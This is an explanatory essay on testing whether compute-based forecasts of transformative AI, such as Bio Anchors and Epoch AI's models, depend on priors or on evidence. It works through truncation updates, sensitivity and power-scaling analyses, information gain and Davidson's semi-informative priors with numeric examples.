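# Testing whether compute-based AI timeline forecasts are driven by priors or by evidence

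## How a compute-based forecast turns an assumed requirement into a date

A compute-based forecast predicts when advanced AI will arrive. The forecaster estimates how much computation would be needed to train it, projects how much developers will have each year, and finds the first year in which they will have enough. These forecasts are usually about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The landmark example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and known as Bio Anchors.

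Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, split Cotra's question into how much computation transformative AI would need and when somebody could afford it. Forecasters can estimate when that computation could become affordable by extrapolating records of chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. They have to estimate the requirement from analogy or theory, because nobody has trained a transformative AI and measured how much computation it takes. Critics suspect that the resulting date merely repeats the assumed requirement. Whether they are right depends on how the calculation turns that assumption into a date.

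### Units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, whereas FLOP per second measures hardware speed. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Forecasters compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so a run of 10^26 FLOP is three OOM larger than GPT-3's.

A better algorithm gets the same result from fewer operations, so forecasters multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year and call the product effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses Epoch's data to put the recent growth of physical compute at a factor of 3.6 a year and that of algorithmic efficiency at a factor of 3.0. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of about 10.7 a year, slightly more than one order of magnitude.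 The frontier is the effective compute of the largest training run so far.

### The core formula

Let R be the effective compute that training the target AI requires, and E(t) the effective compute of the largest run that developers can manage in year t. The forecaster does not know R, and so describes it with a requirement distribution, which assigns a probability to each range of possible values. The forecast is then one line:

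P(arrival by year t) = P(R ≤ E(t))

E(t) already includes gains from better algorithms, so R stays fixed while E(t) rises towards it. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains the same condition in terms of money. He estimated that training a model somewhat larger than a human brain on the hardest human tasks would cost around a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices. The forecast date is when the falling cost of training equals the growing budget for it.

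If effective compute grows by a steady g orders of magnitude a year, the waiting time for any particular requirement is simple division:

years to wait = (log10 R − log10 of the frontier) / g

As a hypothetical example, suppose the frontier stands at 10^26 effective FLOP and rises by one order of magnitude a year. The forecaster believes the requirement lies between 10^22 and 10^42, and gives each of the twenty orders of magnitude in that range a 5% chance. In four years the frontier would be at 10^30, above eight of those twenty orders of magnitude, so the chance of arrival within four years is 40%. The median requirement is 10^32, which developers would reach in six years.

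Forecasters' own distributions for the required compute are wide. Cotra's gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a personal estimate, as of May 2023, centred near 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

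### Updating on the absence of the target

The invented forecast wrongly gives a 20% chance that the target AI already exists, because four of its twenty orders of magnitude lie below today's frontier. The forecaster should use the fact that this AI does not yet exist.

Bayes' rule is a method for updating a probability distribution on a piece of data. The distribution before the update is the prior. The likelihood of each possible value of the unknown quantity is how probable the data would be if that value were the true one. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood at each value, then rescaling so that the total is one, gives the updated distribution, called the posterior.

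Here the piece of data is that developers have reached the frontier and have no transformative AI to show for it. In the simplest treatment, that outcome would be impossible if the requirement lay at or below the frontier (likelihood zero) and certain if it lay above (likelihood one). Multiplying by zero deletes everything below the frontier, and rescaling enlarges the remainder. This is the truncation rule. With F for the frontier, it reads:

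P(R ≤ x, given R > F) = [P(R ≤ x) − P(R ≤ F)] / [1 − P(R ≤ F)]

In the example sixteen orders of magnitude survive, and the chance of each goes up from 5% to 6.25%.

| Years from now | Frontier (effective FLOP) | Chance of arrival before truncation | Chance of arrival after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 10^30 | 40% | 25% |
| 8 | 10^34 | 60% | 50% |
| 12 | 10^38 | 80% | 75% |
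| 16 | 10^42 | 100% | 100% |

The evidence lengthens the median wait from six years to eight, but it doesn't change the relative odds of any two requirements above the frontier. The forecaster still considers a requirement just over 10^26 exactly as likely as one just under 10^42. A prior with any other shape would also keep that shape above the frontier after the update.

A hard cut at the frontier also assumes too much. A developer might have had enough compute and failed to use it well, or might never have tried. Cotra therefore softened the rule, using AlphaStar as her reference point. This system plays the video game StarCraft II and took about 10^23 FLOP and roughly a million dollars to train. She reasoned that if a run of that size could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one, or at least have had a massive economic impact by trying. She set the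 probability of requirements below 10^23 to about zero and left the probabilities above 10^27 unchanged. Between those points, she made the reduction shrink evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^25 lost half its probability before rescaling. She offered this only as a way to "loosely approximate a Bayesian update". The adjustment removed about 30% of the probability from the hypothesis with the lowest compute requirements, about 10% from another, and less than 5% from each of the other four.

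### Three things called "the prior"

Arguments about whether priors drive these forecasts often go wrong because the participants mean different things by the word.

Many people use "prior" for the requirement distribution, or for any input that a modeler set by judgement. Epoch AI says each of Cotra's hypotheses begins with a prior based on biological evidence, which she then adjusts and weights. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses "prior distributions" for the ranges from which the model draws its parameters. "Elicited input" is a clearer name for a value or range set by the judgement of the modeler or of people the modeler polled.

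In the strict statistical sense, a distribution is a prior only relative to some data. Cotra uses the word this way when she refers to the "prior (untruncated) distribution" of a hypothesis, meaning the distribution before she removed the low values. A modeler can also make judgements after the update, as Cotra did when she chose the final weights for her hypotheses.

Readers also have their own beliefs about dates before they open the report. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* complains that the report did not change its author's view. He had thought before 2020 that AI was "very roughly 10 to 100 years away", and still thought so after reading and admiring the report. Whether a forecast changes a reader's mind is a fair test of whether it is informative, but a poor test of whether evidence shaped it. A model built entirely from careful measurements could match what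 the reader already believed, and a model built from guesses could change the reader's mind completely.

### Forward simulation

Most published models are forward simulations with little or no formal updating. The computer draws one value for each uncertain input from the range that the modeler supplied, simulates the years in order, and records when effective compute passes the requirement. It repeats this many times with new draws. Epoch AI's interactive model states the condition as A × I × F > T, where A is the multiplier from better algorithms, I is the money that developers invest in a training run in a given year, F is the number of FLOP that each dollar buys, and T is the requirement. The probability of TAI by that year is the percentage of simulations that meet the condition. The condition is the core formula with uncertainty on both sides of the inequality.

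This forward simulation weights every draw equally and doesn't compare any of them with the historical record. A fully Bayesian model would give less weight to combinations of inputs that account poorly for the past two decades of AI. In a forward simulation, evidence can affect the forecast only through the input ranges the modeler chooses, so the spread of dates reflects only the uncertainty the modeler included. Cotra's model uses single numbers for the growth inputs, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that the final distribution therefore leaves out uncertainty about them.

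The main published models from 2020 to 2026 are:

- Bio Anchors (2020), which derives six candidate requirements from the human brain, the genome and evolution and combines them by judged weights.
- Epoch's Direct Approach (2023), which derives the requirement from scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's prediction error to its size and training data.
- AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which extrapolates the time horizon of AI systems, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.
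- AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), its successor, which forecasts among other milestones the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.
- METR's simpler model (2026), which reduces the AI Futures Model to a few parameters and forecasts when AI will do 99% of AI research and development.

The later models replace the direct guess at a training requirement with a link between effective compute and what AI systems can do. They still need a figure for how much effective compute is enough.

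### Measured, elicited and structural inputs

Evidence enters the forecast through its inputs, so the source of each input matters. A measured input is fitted to data. For example, the baseline rate of algorithmic progress in Epoch's model comes from a study of computer vision, which found a gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. An elicited input comes from judgement. Cotra gave 30% to the hypothesis she found most likely and 5% to the one she found least likely, and wrote that such weights are "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

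Structural inputs are assumptions about the shapes of the curves, such as that spending grows exponentially until it nears a fixed share of the world economy, or that a quantity follows a lognormal distribution. Whether progress speeds up or continues at a constant rate is also a structural choice. These inputs are easier to miss because they look like mathematics and have no error bars. Sensitivity analysis, which varies the numbers in a model to see how much its output changes, usually leaves the shapes fixed.

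A single quantity in a model can mix measurement, judgment and structural assumptions. In its forecast of transformative AI, Epoch AI takes a measured rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision and multiplies it by a factor for how much faster or slower progress will be in potentially transformative models. That factor and the ceiling on total algorithmic progress both come from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. The rule for how growth slows near the ceiling is a structural assumption. Until July 2023, the poll supplied the whole rate. Switching to a published estimate was an improvement, but the forecast still depends on a multiplier set by judgment.

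Inputs based on measurement can still be imprecise. METR names two key uncertainties behind timelines. One is how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate, which is mostly a matter of judgement and curve shape. The other is how to measure algorithmic progress, even though this looks like the most empirical input.

### The charge in a weak and a strong form

The complaint that compute-based forecasts are driven by priors covers two claims, and people often cite evidence for one as if it established the other.

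The weak form of the claim is that the date is sensitive to judgment. Changing the elicited inputs within a range that informed people would accept moves the forecast by years or decades. Modelers mostly concede this. In December 2025, AI 2027 added a disclaimer to its forecast saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and that the evidence is too thin to do without it.

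The strong form of the claim is that the data make almost no difference. The model would produce much the same date from other measurements, including ones that ought to be alarming or reassuring. This claim is far more damaging than the weak one and does not follow from it.

The invented forecast shows why. Moving the judged range up by six orders of magnitude, to between 10^28 and 10^48, lengthens the median wait from eight years to twelve, so the weak form is true of this forecast. If the range stays where it was but researchers measure growth in effective compute at half an order of magnitude a year, the median wait doubles from eight years to sixteen. The date therefore depends on the data as well as the judgement, and the strong form is false. The strong form would be true only of a different model, such as one whose growth curve reaches infinity after a fixed number of years wherever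 it starts. New measurements of the starting point could then hardly change the date.

Critics also disagree about which assumption drives the forecast. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued, in Astral Codex Ten's summary, that Bio Anchors is a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper computer chips, continues indefinitely. That objection concerns the growth side of the calculation, which forecasters can at least check against records. The strong form is more convincing against the requirement side, because the only observation that bears directly on the requirement is that nobody has built the target AI yet. Under the truncation rule, a forecaster cannot use that observation to judge whether 10^30 FLOP is more likely to be enough than 10^40.

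## Varying the width of the requirement distribution

Truncation doesn't change the relative odds above the frontier, so the modeler has to decide how to spread probability there. The most direct way to test how much that decision matters is to change the prior width (the number of orders of magnitude that the requirement distribution spans) and rerun the forecast with the frontier, the growth rate and every other input held fixed.

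The tester should separately record the median date, the chance of arrival in the next few years, and the chance of a very late arrival, because these often move by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions.

A similar comparison has been published for Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model (2023), which simulates investment, research and automation together to forecast when AI could do every task in the economy. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents 10,000 simulations of the model, then a second, "aggressive" set that changes only the requirement distribution. In the original set, the median requirement is about 10^36 FLOP. *Monte Carlo analysis* reports a median date of 2043 for full automation, with a 10% chance by mid-2029 and an 11% chance that it does not happen before 2100. In the aggressive set, the median requirement is 10^31 FLOP. A commenter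 on Epoch AI's compute-based framework quoted the results of that set as a median date of late 2033 and a 28% chance before 2030. The change moved the median date about ten years earlier and nearly tripled the chance of full automation by about 2030.

That comparison moved the centre of the distribution by five orders of magnitude, so it can't isolate the effect of width. Simpler cases can.

### A uniform distribution

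Suppose the forecaster spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in some range, and the truncation rule then removes everything below the frontier. Let c be the frontier and b the top of the range, both in orders of magnitude, and let the frontier rise by g orders of magnitude a year. After t years it has passed gt of the b − c orders of magnitude that were left, so until it reaches the top:

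P(arrival within t years) = gt / (b − c)

Setting this to one half gives the median:

median wait = (b − c) / (2g)

In these formulas, only the range's width above the frontier matters. Lowering the bottom of the original range from 10^22 to 10^12 doesn't change the results, because truncation removes the whole extension.

The forecast depends on that remaining width and the growth rate only through their ratio. Doubling the width delays every date in the forecast, including the median, exactly as much as halving the growth rate does. Someone who saw only the dates could not tell a wide distribution with fast growth from a narrow one with slow growth.

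Suppose the frontier is at 10^26 FLOP and grows by one order of magnitude a year. These round numbers are not far from the real ones. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the physical compute behind frontier language models grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, not counting gains from better algorithms.

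If the range ends at 10^36, ten orders of magnitude remain, each of the next ten years has a 10% chance of arrival, and the median wait is five years. If the range ends at 10^46, each of the next twenty years has a 5% chance, and the median wait is ten years. With no new evidence about AI, this change lowers the chance of arrival within two years from 20% to 10% and raises the chance of waiting more than twelve years from zero to 40%.

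### A bell curve

Now suppose the forecaster has a central guess and considers requirements less likely the further they lie from it. The author of Epoch AI's compute-based framework gave such a guess as a personal view, centred near 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. The simplest reading of those figures is a bell curve on the log scale. With the same frontier and growth rate as before, the centre lies six years away. If s is the standard deviation and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the truncated forecast is:

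P(arrival within t years) = [Φ((t − 6)/s) − Φ(−6/s)] / [1 − Φ(−6/s)]

Doubling the standard deviation several times gives these results:

| Standard deviation (OOM) | Median wait | Chance within two years | Chance of waiting over twelve years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.0 years | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 6.1 years | 7% | 2% |
| 6 | 7.2 years | 11% | 19% |
| 12 | 10.8 years | 9% | 45% |

Widening the distribution from 3 to 6 adds only about a year to the median, but it raises the two-year chance by more than half and makes a wait of over twelve years eight times as likely. Widening it from 1.5 to 3 barely moves the median but raises the two-year chance from one in 250 to one in 14.

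The median changes with the standard deviation only because truncation removes more of a wider curve, about 2% of the probability when the standard deviation is 3 and 16% when it is 6. Without truncation, the median would stay at six years, because half of a bell curve lies on each side of its centre. The two-year chance first rises because widening the curve moves probability from the centre into the tails, and requirements between 10^26 and 10^28 are in the lower tail. It falls again at a standard deviation of 12 because the curve is then so flat that no span of two orders of magnitude holds much probability.

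The uniform and bell-curve examples differ partly because they hold different points fixed. The uniform range kept its lower end at the frontier while its top rose, so its middle moved from 10^31 to 10^36. The bell curve widened around a fixed centre. A fairer comparison also widens a uniform range around 10^32, from 10^26–10^38 to 10^20–10^44. After truncation at 10^26, the median wait rises from six years to nine. The two-year chance falls from 17% to 11%, whereas doubling the bell curve's standard deviation from 3 to 6 raised it from 7% to 11%. The shape therefore affects even the direction of the change, and a claim that a forecast is sensitive to width is hard to interpret without knowing the shape, the point held fixed and the output.

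*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that Cotra had left out uncertainty about growth. One reader replied that more uncertainty would thicken the early tail as well as the late one, and so should raise the probability of arrival by 2030. This holds for the bell curve between standard deviations of 3 and 6, but the uniform range shows that it doesn't hold in general.

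The shape of a distribution can also alter a published probability when the forecaster's beliefs have hardly changed. The Epoch AI framework's author first published a curve of arrival dates that gave transformative AI a 2% chance before 2030. After criticism, the author raised the figure to 5% and later 18%, explaining that the edit mostly reflected a better compromise in drawing the curve. The drawing tool could not easily produce a curve that stayed very low until 2027 and then climbed steeply, so the author accepted too little probability just after 2027 in one version and too much before it in the next.

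Halving the growth rate doubles every wait, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, this adds about six years to the median, while doubling the standard deviation adds about one. The median in this example depends far more on growth, which researchers can at least measure up to the present, than on how unsure the forecaster is about the requirement. It also depends heavily on the centre of the curve, which the width test does not vary.

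### Changing one input or several

The width test is a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, in which the tester changes a single input and keeps all the others at their central values. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of models used to value investments, reports that most practitioners take sensitivity analysis to mean only this. The method is appealing because any change in the output must come from the one input that changed.

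The weakness is that inputs can interact. *Takeoff speeds update* reran Davidson's model, which had put full automation at about 2040, with newer figures. Raising the growth of effective compute from a factor of 2.5 a year to about 12 brought the date forward to late 2034. Lowering the requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32, with growth left as it was, brought it to 2032. Making both changes brought it to late 2028. Faster growth therefore brings the date forward by a little over five years at the old requirement but only about three at the new one, because a lower requirement leaves fewer orders of magnitude to cover.

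With many inputs, the one-at-a-time method misses almost all combinations of their values. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains this geometrically. The possible values of three inputs can be represented as a cube. A tester who starts at the centre and changes only one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tested lie within the sphere that just touches the faces, which fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills less than 0.25% of the space.

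A global sensitivity analysis moves all the inputs together, usually by drawing thousands of random combinations, and then works out how much each input contributed to the spread of results. One common measure is the first-order index. It is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody learned the true value of one input:

first-order index of x = Var(E[y given x]) / Var(y)

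Here y is the output, E means the average and Var the variance.

Global methods cover the unexplored combinations, but they can't independently judge how wide the requirement distribution should be. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) notes that they generally need a probability distribution over the inputs, which here includes the distribution in dispute. Suppose the requirement has a uniform distribution from 10^26 to 10^36, and each order of magnitude of growth is equally likely to take 0.8 or 1.2 years. Learning the requirement would then remove about 86% of the variance in the waiting time, and learning the growth rate about 10%, with the rest coming from their interaction. If the forecaster had instead confined the requirement to between 10^30 and 10^32, with the same centre, its share would fall to 25% and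 that of growth would rise to 74%, so claiming to know more about the requirement would make growth the more important input.

The forecast can also change substantially while the index stays the same. If the top of the wide range rises from 10^36 to 10^46, the median wait doubles, but both indices are unchanged. The first-order index measures how the uncertainty divides between inputs, so it can't replace changing the bounds and checking how the dates respond. Global rankings also average over the whole input space, and *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations* (2025) warns that they may not describe a model's behaviour in every region of it. For example, the growth correction in Davidson's model has a smaller effect at a low requirement than at a high one.

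Some timeline models combine the two methods. METR varied one parameter of its simpler model at a time while drawing all the others at random from their priors, then plotted the median year of 99% automation. This avoids tying the result to one central scenario. But a plot of medians would not have shown most of the change in the bell curve above, where the early and late probabilities changed far more than the median.

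### Power-scaling

Statisticians have a more formal version of the width test. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, proposed raising the prior to a power α, recomputing the posterior, and then doing the same to the likelihood:

prior scaled: posterior ∝ prior^α × likelihood

likelihood scaled: posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α

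The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and each result has to be rescaled so that its total probability is one. A power below one weakens a component and a power above one strengthens it. Raising the likelihood to a power is roughly like changing the number of independent observations.

If the posterior responds to the likelihood but hardly to the prior, the data dominate. If it responds to both, the prior and the data may conflict. If it responds to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data add little. Kallioinen and colleagues measure the distance between the old and new posteriors and treat a sensitivity of 0.05 as a warning. For a standard normal distribution, that means the mean moves by about 0.3 standard deviations when α changes by a factor of two.

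In one of their tests, they predicted body fat from thirteen measurements and gave every coefficient the same prior, which they meant to be vague. The diagnostic flagged the coefficient for wrist circumference. Wrists vary much less in size than abdomens, so the prior was tighter than intended for that coefficient. When they rescaled the priors to suit the data, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the warning disappeared.

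For a bell curve, power-scaling is equivalent to the width test. It keeps the centre and multiplies the standard deviation by α^(−1/2), so doubling the standard deviation from 3 to 6 means setting α to one quarter. The method was designed for much smaller changes, with α close to one, which lets testers reweight simulations they have already run instead of running new ones. The weights can become unreliable when the change is large, so a tester who wants to double the standard deviation may do better to rerun the forecast.

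Power-scaling doesn't change a uniform prior. The prior has a constant height inside its range and is zero outside it. Raising that height to a power gives another constant, which rescaling returns to the original height, and zero stays zero. A range ending at 10^36 still ends there for any value of α. The method would therefore show no sensitivity to the prior, even though moving the upper end to 10^46 doubles the median wait. Kallioinen and colleagues note that power-scaling doesn't affect flat priors, never extends a distribution beyond its original bounds, and can't shift a distribution's location without changing something else too.

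The truncation rule's likelihood also stays the same when raised to any positive power, because it is always zero or one. A truncated uniform forecast would therefore show no sensitivity to its prior or to its data, and testers have to move its bounds by hand. Cotra's softer adjustment would show at least slight sensitivity. Squaring it would cut the probability of a requirement of 10^25 to a quarter of its original value before rescaling, instead of a half. Requirements above 10^27 would keep their relative odds.

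### A fair range of widths

A fair test uses widths for the requirement distribution that an informed person could defend, because anyone can make a forecast look arbitrary by widening the distribution far enough, or robust by barely widening it.

The personal estimate with a standard deviation of 3 is a reasonable starting point. It puts about 95% of the probability, before truncation, between 10^26 and 10^38. People also disagree about the centre. A commenter on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's summary of his model, guessed that the middle 70% of AI safety researchers would choose requirements within two orders of magnitude of 10^31. If their views follow a bell curve, that is a standard deviation of about 1.9. Combining this disagreement with an individual uncertainty of 3 gives a standard deviation of about 3.6. This figure is rough because it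 relies on one person's guess about researchers' views.

Cotra's distribution is at the wide end. If its range of 10^24 to 10^50 spans two standard deviations either side of the centre, its standard deviation is 6.5 orders of magnitude. The step from 3 to 6 in the table therefore covers most of the range that published views support.

The table's other two rows are harder to defend. A standard deviation of 1.5 implies 95% confidence that the requirement lies within a factor of a thousand of 10^32, and nobody has evidence that precise. A standard deviation of 12 puts substantial probability on requirements far below the compute developers have already used to train systems. Truncation removes those values, but the rest of the distribution still extends well beyond 10^50.

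The tester should also move the centre, in a separate run. According to the same commenter, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo set his requirement at 3 × 10^29, while Davidson's median was 10^36. With a standard deviation of 3 and the example's frontier and growth, those centres give median waits of about four and ten years. The chance within two years is 21% for the low centre and 0.3% for the high one. These figures ignore small differences in the reference year for algorithms. Disagreement about the centre therefore affects this forecast much more than disagreement about the width.

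Comparisons between inputs need the same care, because doubling the width and halving the growth rate may not be equally plausible changes. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of frontier training compute since 2020 is a factor of 4 to 6 a year. Moving from one end of that interval to the other changes the wait to reach a given requirement by less than a third, even if algorithms contribute nothing. Future growth is less certain, because spending could slow, but a tester who halves the growth rate still needs a reason to think it might halve.

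### Sensitivity and lack of evidence

If a forecast moves by a decade under a fair test, the requirement distribution has a large influence on the date, which is the weak form of the charge. The forecast may still rest on evidence, because an input can be influential whether it came from measurement or intuition. In the uniform formula, for example, the median responds exactly as strongly to growth as to the remaining width, but that doesn't make growth a guess. *Now this is forecasting*, a summary of Epoch's Direct Approach, says that changing the uncertain parameters moves that model's median date significantly, though the model also uses scaling laws fitted to data.

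A result that depends mostly on the prior can still rest on evidence, because the prior can contain evidence. Kallioinen and colleagues describe a researcher who studies a rare event in a new population. Earlier research suggests a rate of about one in 1,000, and the researcher's first 100 observations are all negative. The result will be sensitive to the prior, because 100 negatives provide little information about so rare an event. If the earlier research is worth 1,000 observations with one positive, the estimate moves only from one in 1,000 to one in 1,100. The absence of transformative AI so far is a similar run of negatives, so forecasts also depend on what the forecaster knew beforehand. Widening the requirement distribution cannot show whether that knowledge is as solid as the earlier research in the example.

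For this reason, Kallioinen and colleagues advise against adjusting priors just to make the warnings stop. They corrected the wrist prior because they had made it too tight by accident. If they had deliberately made it that tight, based on real knowledge, changing it might have been wrong.

Low sensitivity can also mislead. Saltelli and colleagues note that an honest analysis may produce an inconveniently wide spread of results, which tempts modelers to "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs. They recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the input ranges. A forecaster who confined the requirement to two orders of magnitude, as in the calculation above, would make it look like a minor input without learning anything about it.

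## Comparing the distribution before and after the data

A forecast can be sensitive to the modeler's judgement and still depend heavily on data. To find out how much the data matters, a tester can run the model with and without it and measure the difference between the two distributions. If they are nearly the same, the modeler would have published much the same forecast without the data.

The comparison is easy when the data are added in a separate step, as in the truncation rule. Most forward simulations have no such step, so the tester has to reconstruct the "before" distribution or use one from a forecaster who left the data out.

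### Information gain and contraction

Statisticians measure the difference in two common ways. Information gain, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, is an average taken over the posterior:

information gain = Σ posterior(x) × log2[posterior(x) / prior(x)]

The sum is over every possible value x and is measured in bits. Ruling out half of the prior probability yields one bit. The gain is zero only if the posterior equals the prior.

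Contraction compares widths:

contraction = 1 − (posterior variance / prior variance)

A contraction of zero means the forecaster is as uncertain as before, and a contraction near one means the data have removed almost all of the uncertainty. The invented forecast spread the requirement evenly from 10^22 to 10^42, with the frontier at 10^26. Truncation yields 0.32 bits and a contraction of 0.36.

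Information gain doesn't measure the direction of a change, and a bad prior can increase it. If the forecaster had started the range at 10^12, truncation would have produced the same posterior, but the gain would have been 0.91 bits. The extra bits come from ruling out requirements that nobody should have taken seriously. A large gain is therefore poor evidence that data shaped a forecast unless the prior was reasonable.

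Contraction does not measure changes that move a distribution without narrowing it, and it can be negative even when the data are very informative. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the requirement lies between 10^24 and 10^26 and spreads the other 10% evenly up to 10^42. If the frontier reaches 10^26 and nobody has built the target AI, the forecaster gains 3.3 bits of information. But all the probability now lies in the wide upper range, so the variance more than doubles and the contraction is about −1.2.

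Unlike information gain, contraction also depends on the scale. In the invented forecast, the update has a contraction of 0.36 when compute is measured in orders of magnitude and −0.24 when it is measured in plain FLOP.

### What the absence of transformative AI can teach

Suppose the only datum is that nobody has built transformative AI yet. Let q be the share of the prior that lies at or below the frontier. Truncation divides the probability of every requirement above the frontier by 1 − q, so the ratio of posterior to prior is 1/(1 − q) for all of them. The average of a constant is the constant itself, so:

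information gain = log2[1 / (1 − q)] = −log2(1 − q)

If q is 0.3, roughly the largest share that Cotra removed from any of her hypotheses, the gain is 0.51 bits. If q is 0.05, the gain is 0.07 bits. Her softer adjustment yields less than a hard cut that removes the same share, because it only makes some requirements less likely instead of excluding them.

The same division by 1 − q explains why the shape of the prior survives. For any two requirements x and y above the frontier, the constant cancels:

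posterior(x) / posterior(y) = prior(x) / prior(y)

The data can fail to favor either of two priors that give very different forecasts. Suppose two forecasters each put 20% of their probability below a frontier of 10^26. The first spreads the remaining 80% evenly over the orders of magnitude up to 10^42, and the second spreads it evenly up to 10^30. Both learn that nobody has built the target AI, and both gain 0.32 bits. If the frontier rises by one order of magnitude a year, the first forecaster now gives a 25% chance of arrival within four years, while the second is certain of it.

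The Bayes factor between two hypotheses is the probability of the data under one divided by their probability under the other. Both forecasters had given an 80% chance to what happened, so the Bayes factor is one, and the outcome gives an undecided reader no reason to favor either forecaster.

The absence of transformative AI so far helps a little to distinguish between priors that put different probabilities on compute requirements below the frontier. A forecaster who put 5% there predicted this absence better than one who put 30% there, with a Bayes factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. This is slight evidence for higher requirements, but it can't be used to estimate how much higher.

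Waiting will provide more information, but slowly. If the frontier reaches 10^30 without success, the forecaster with the wide range gains another 0.42 bits, and the other forecaster turns out to be wrong.

### Data that could separate requirements above the frontier

To change the distribution's shape, a forecaster needs an observation that would be more probable if the requirement were 10^30 than if it were 10^40. Examples might include how quickly AI systems improve as their training compute grows, and partial successes, such as a system that can do some of a research team's work.

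Suppose researchers make a measurement of this kind, and the result is four times as probable if the requirement is below 10^32 as it is if the requirement is higher. The measurement raises the truncated forecast's probability of a requirement between 10^26 and 10^32 from 37.5% to 71%, and shortens the median wait from eight years to a little over four. The information gain is 0.32 bits, the same as from truncation, which had lengthened the median wait by two years.

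To calculate the factor of four, however, the modeler must judge how current AI systems would probably perform if the requirement were 10^40, and nobody has observed a world where that is known to be the requirement. The modeler's judgement can therefore enter the forecast through the likelihood as well as through the prior. A large difference between the distributions before and after the data shows that the data made a difference under the modeler's assumed link between present performance and the requirement, but the tester still has to examine that link.

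### A baseline made with little evidence

A tester could base the "before" distribution on *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021). Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since received only yearly figures on the effort going into AI and the news that nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

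Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and it initially assumes that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N failures, the probability that the next trial also fails is (N + 1)/(N + 2). By 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. The probability of sixteen more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

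This rule gives implausibly high probabilities when applied to 1956. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) calculates that, under the rule, the founders of the field should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", based on how often comparable efforts had succeeded. His comparisons included ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society. He favoured a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for a single year.

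A further input controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With Davidson's preferred setting and a first-trial probability of 1/X, the chance of success in the next m years after n failed years is:

P = m / (X + n + m − 1)

Setting n to zero in this formula gives the forecast without the 64 failures, which can then be compared with the forecast that includes them. The failures rule out the first 64 possible arrival years, so the truncation formula gives the information gain about the arrival year.

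| First-trial probability | Chance within 16 years, before any failures | Chance within 16 years, after 64 failures | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 6.0 bits |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% | 0.72 bits |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 0.28 bits |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.09 bits |

With Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300, six decades of failure to build AGI lower the chance of building it within sixteen years by about one percentage point. Varying the first-trial probability across his favoured range changes that chance by a factor of six. Davidson also concludes that, in his framework, the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036, and that anyone who puts the chance below about 5% must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

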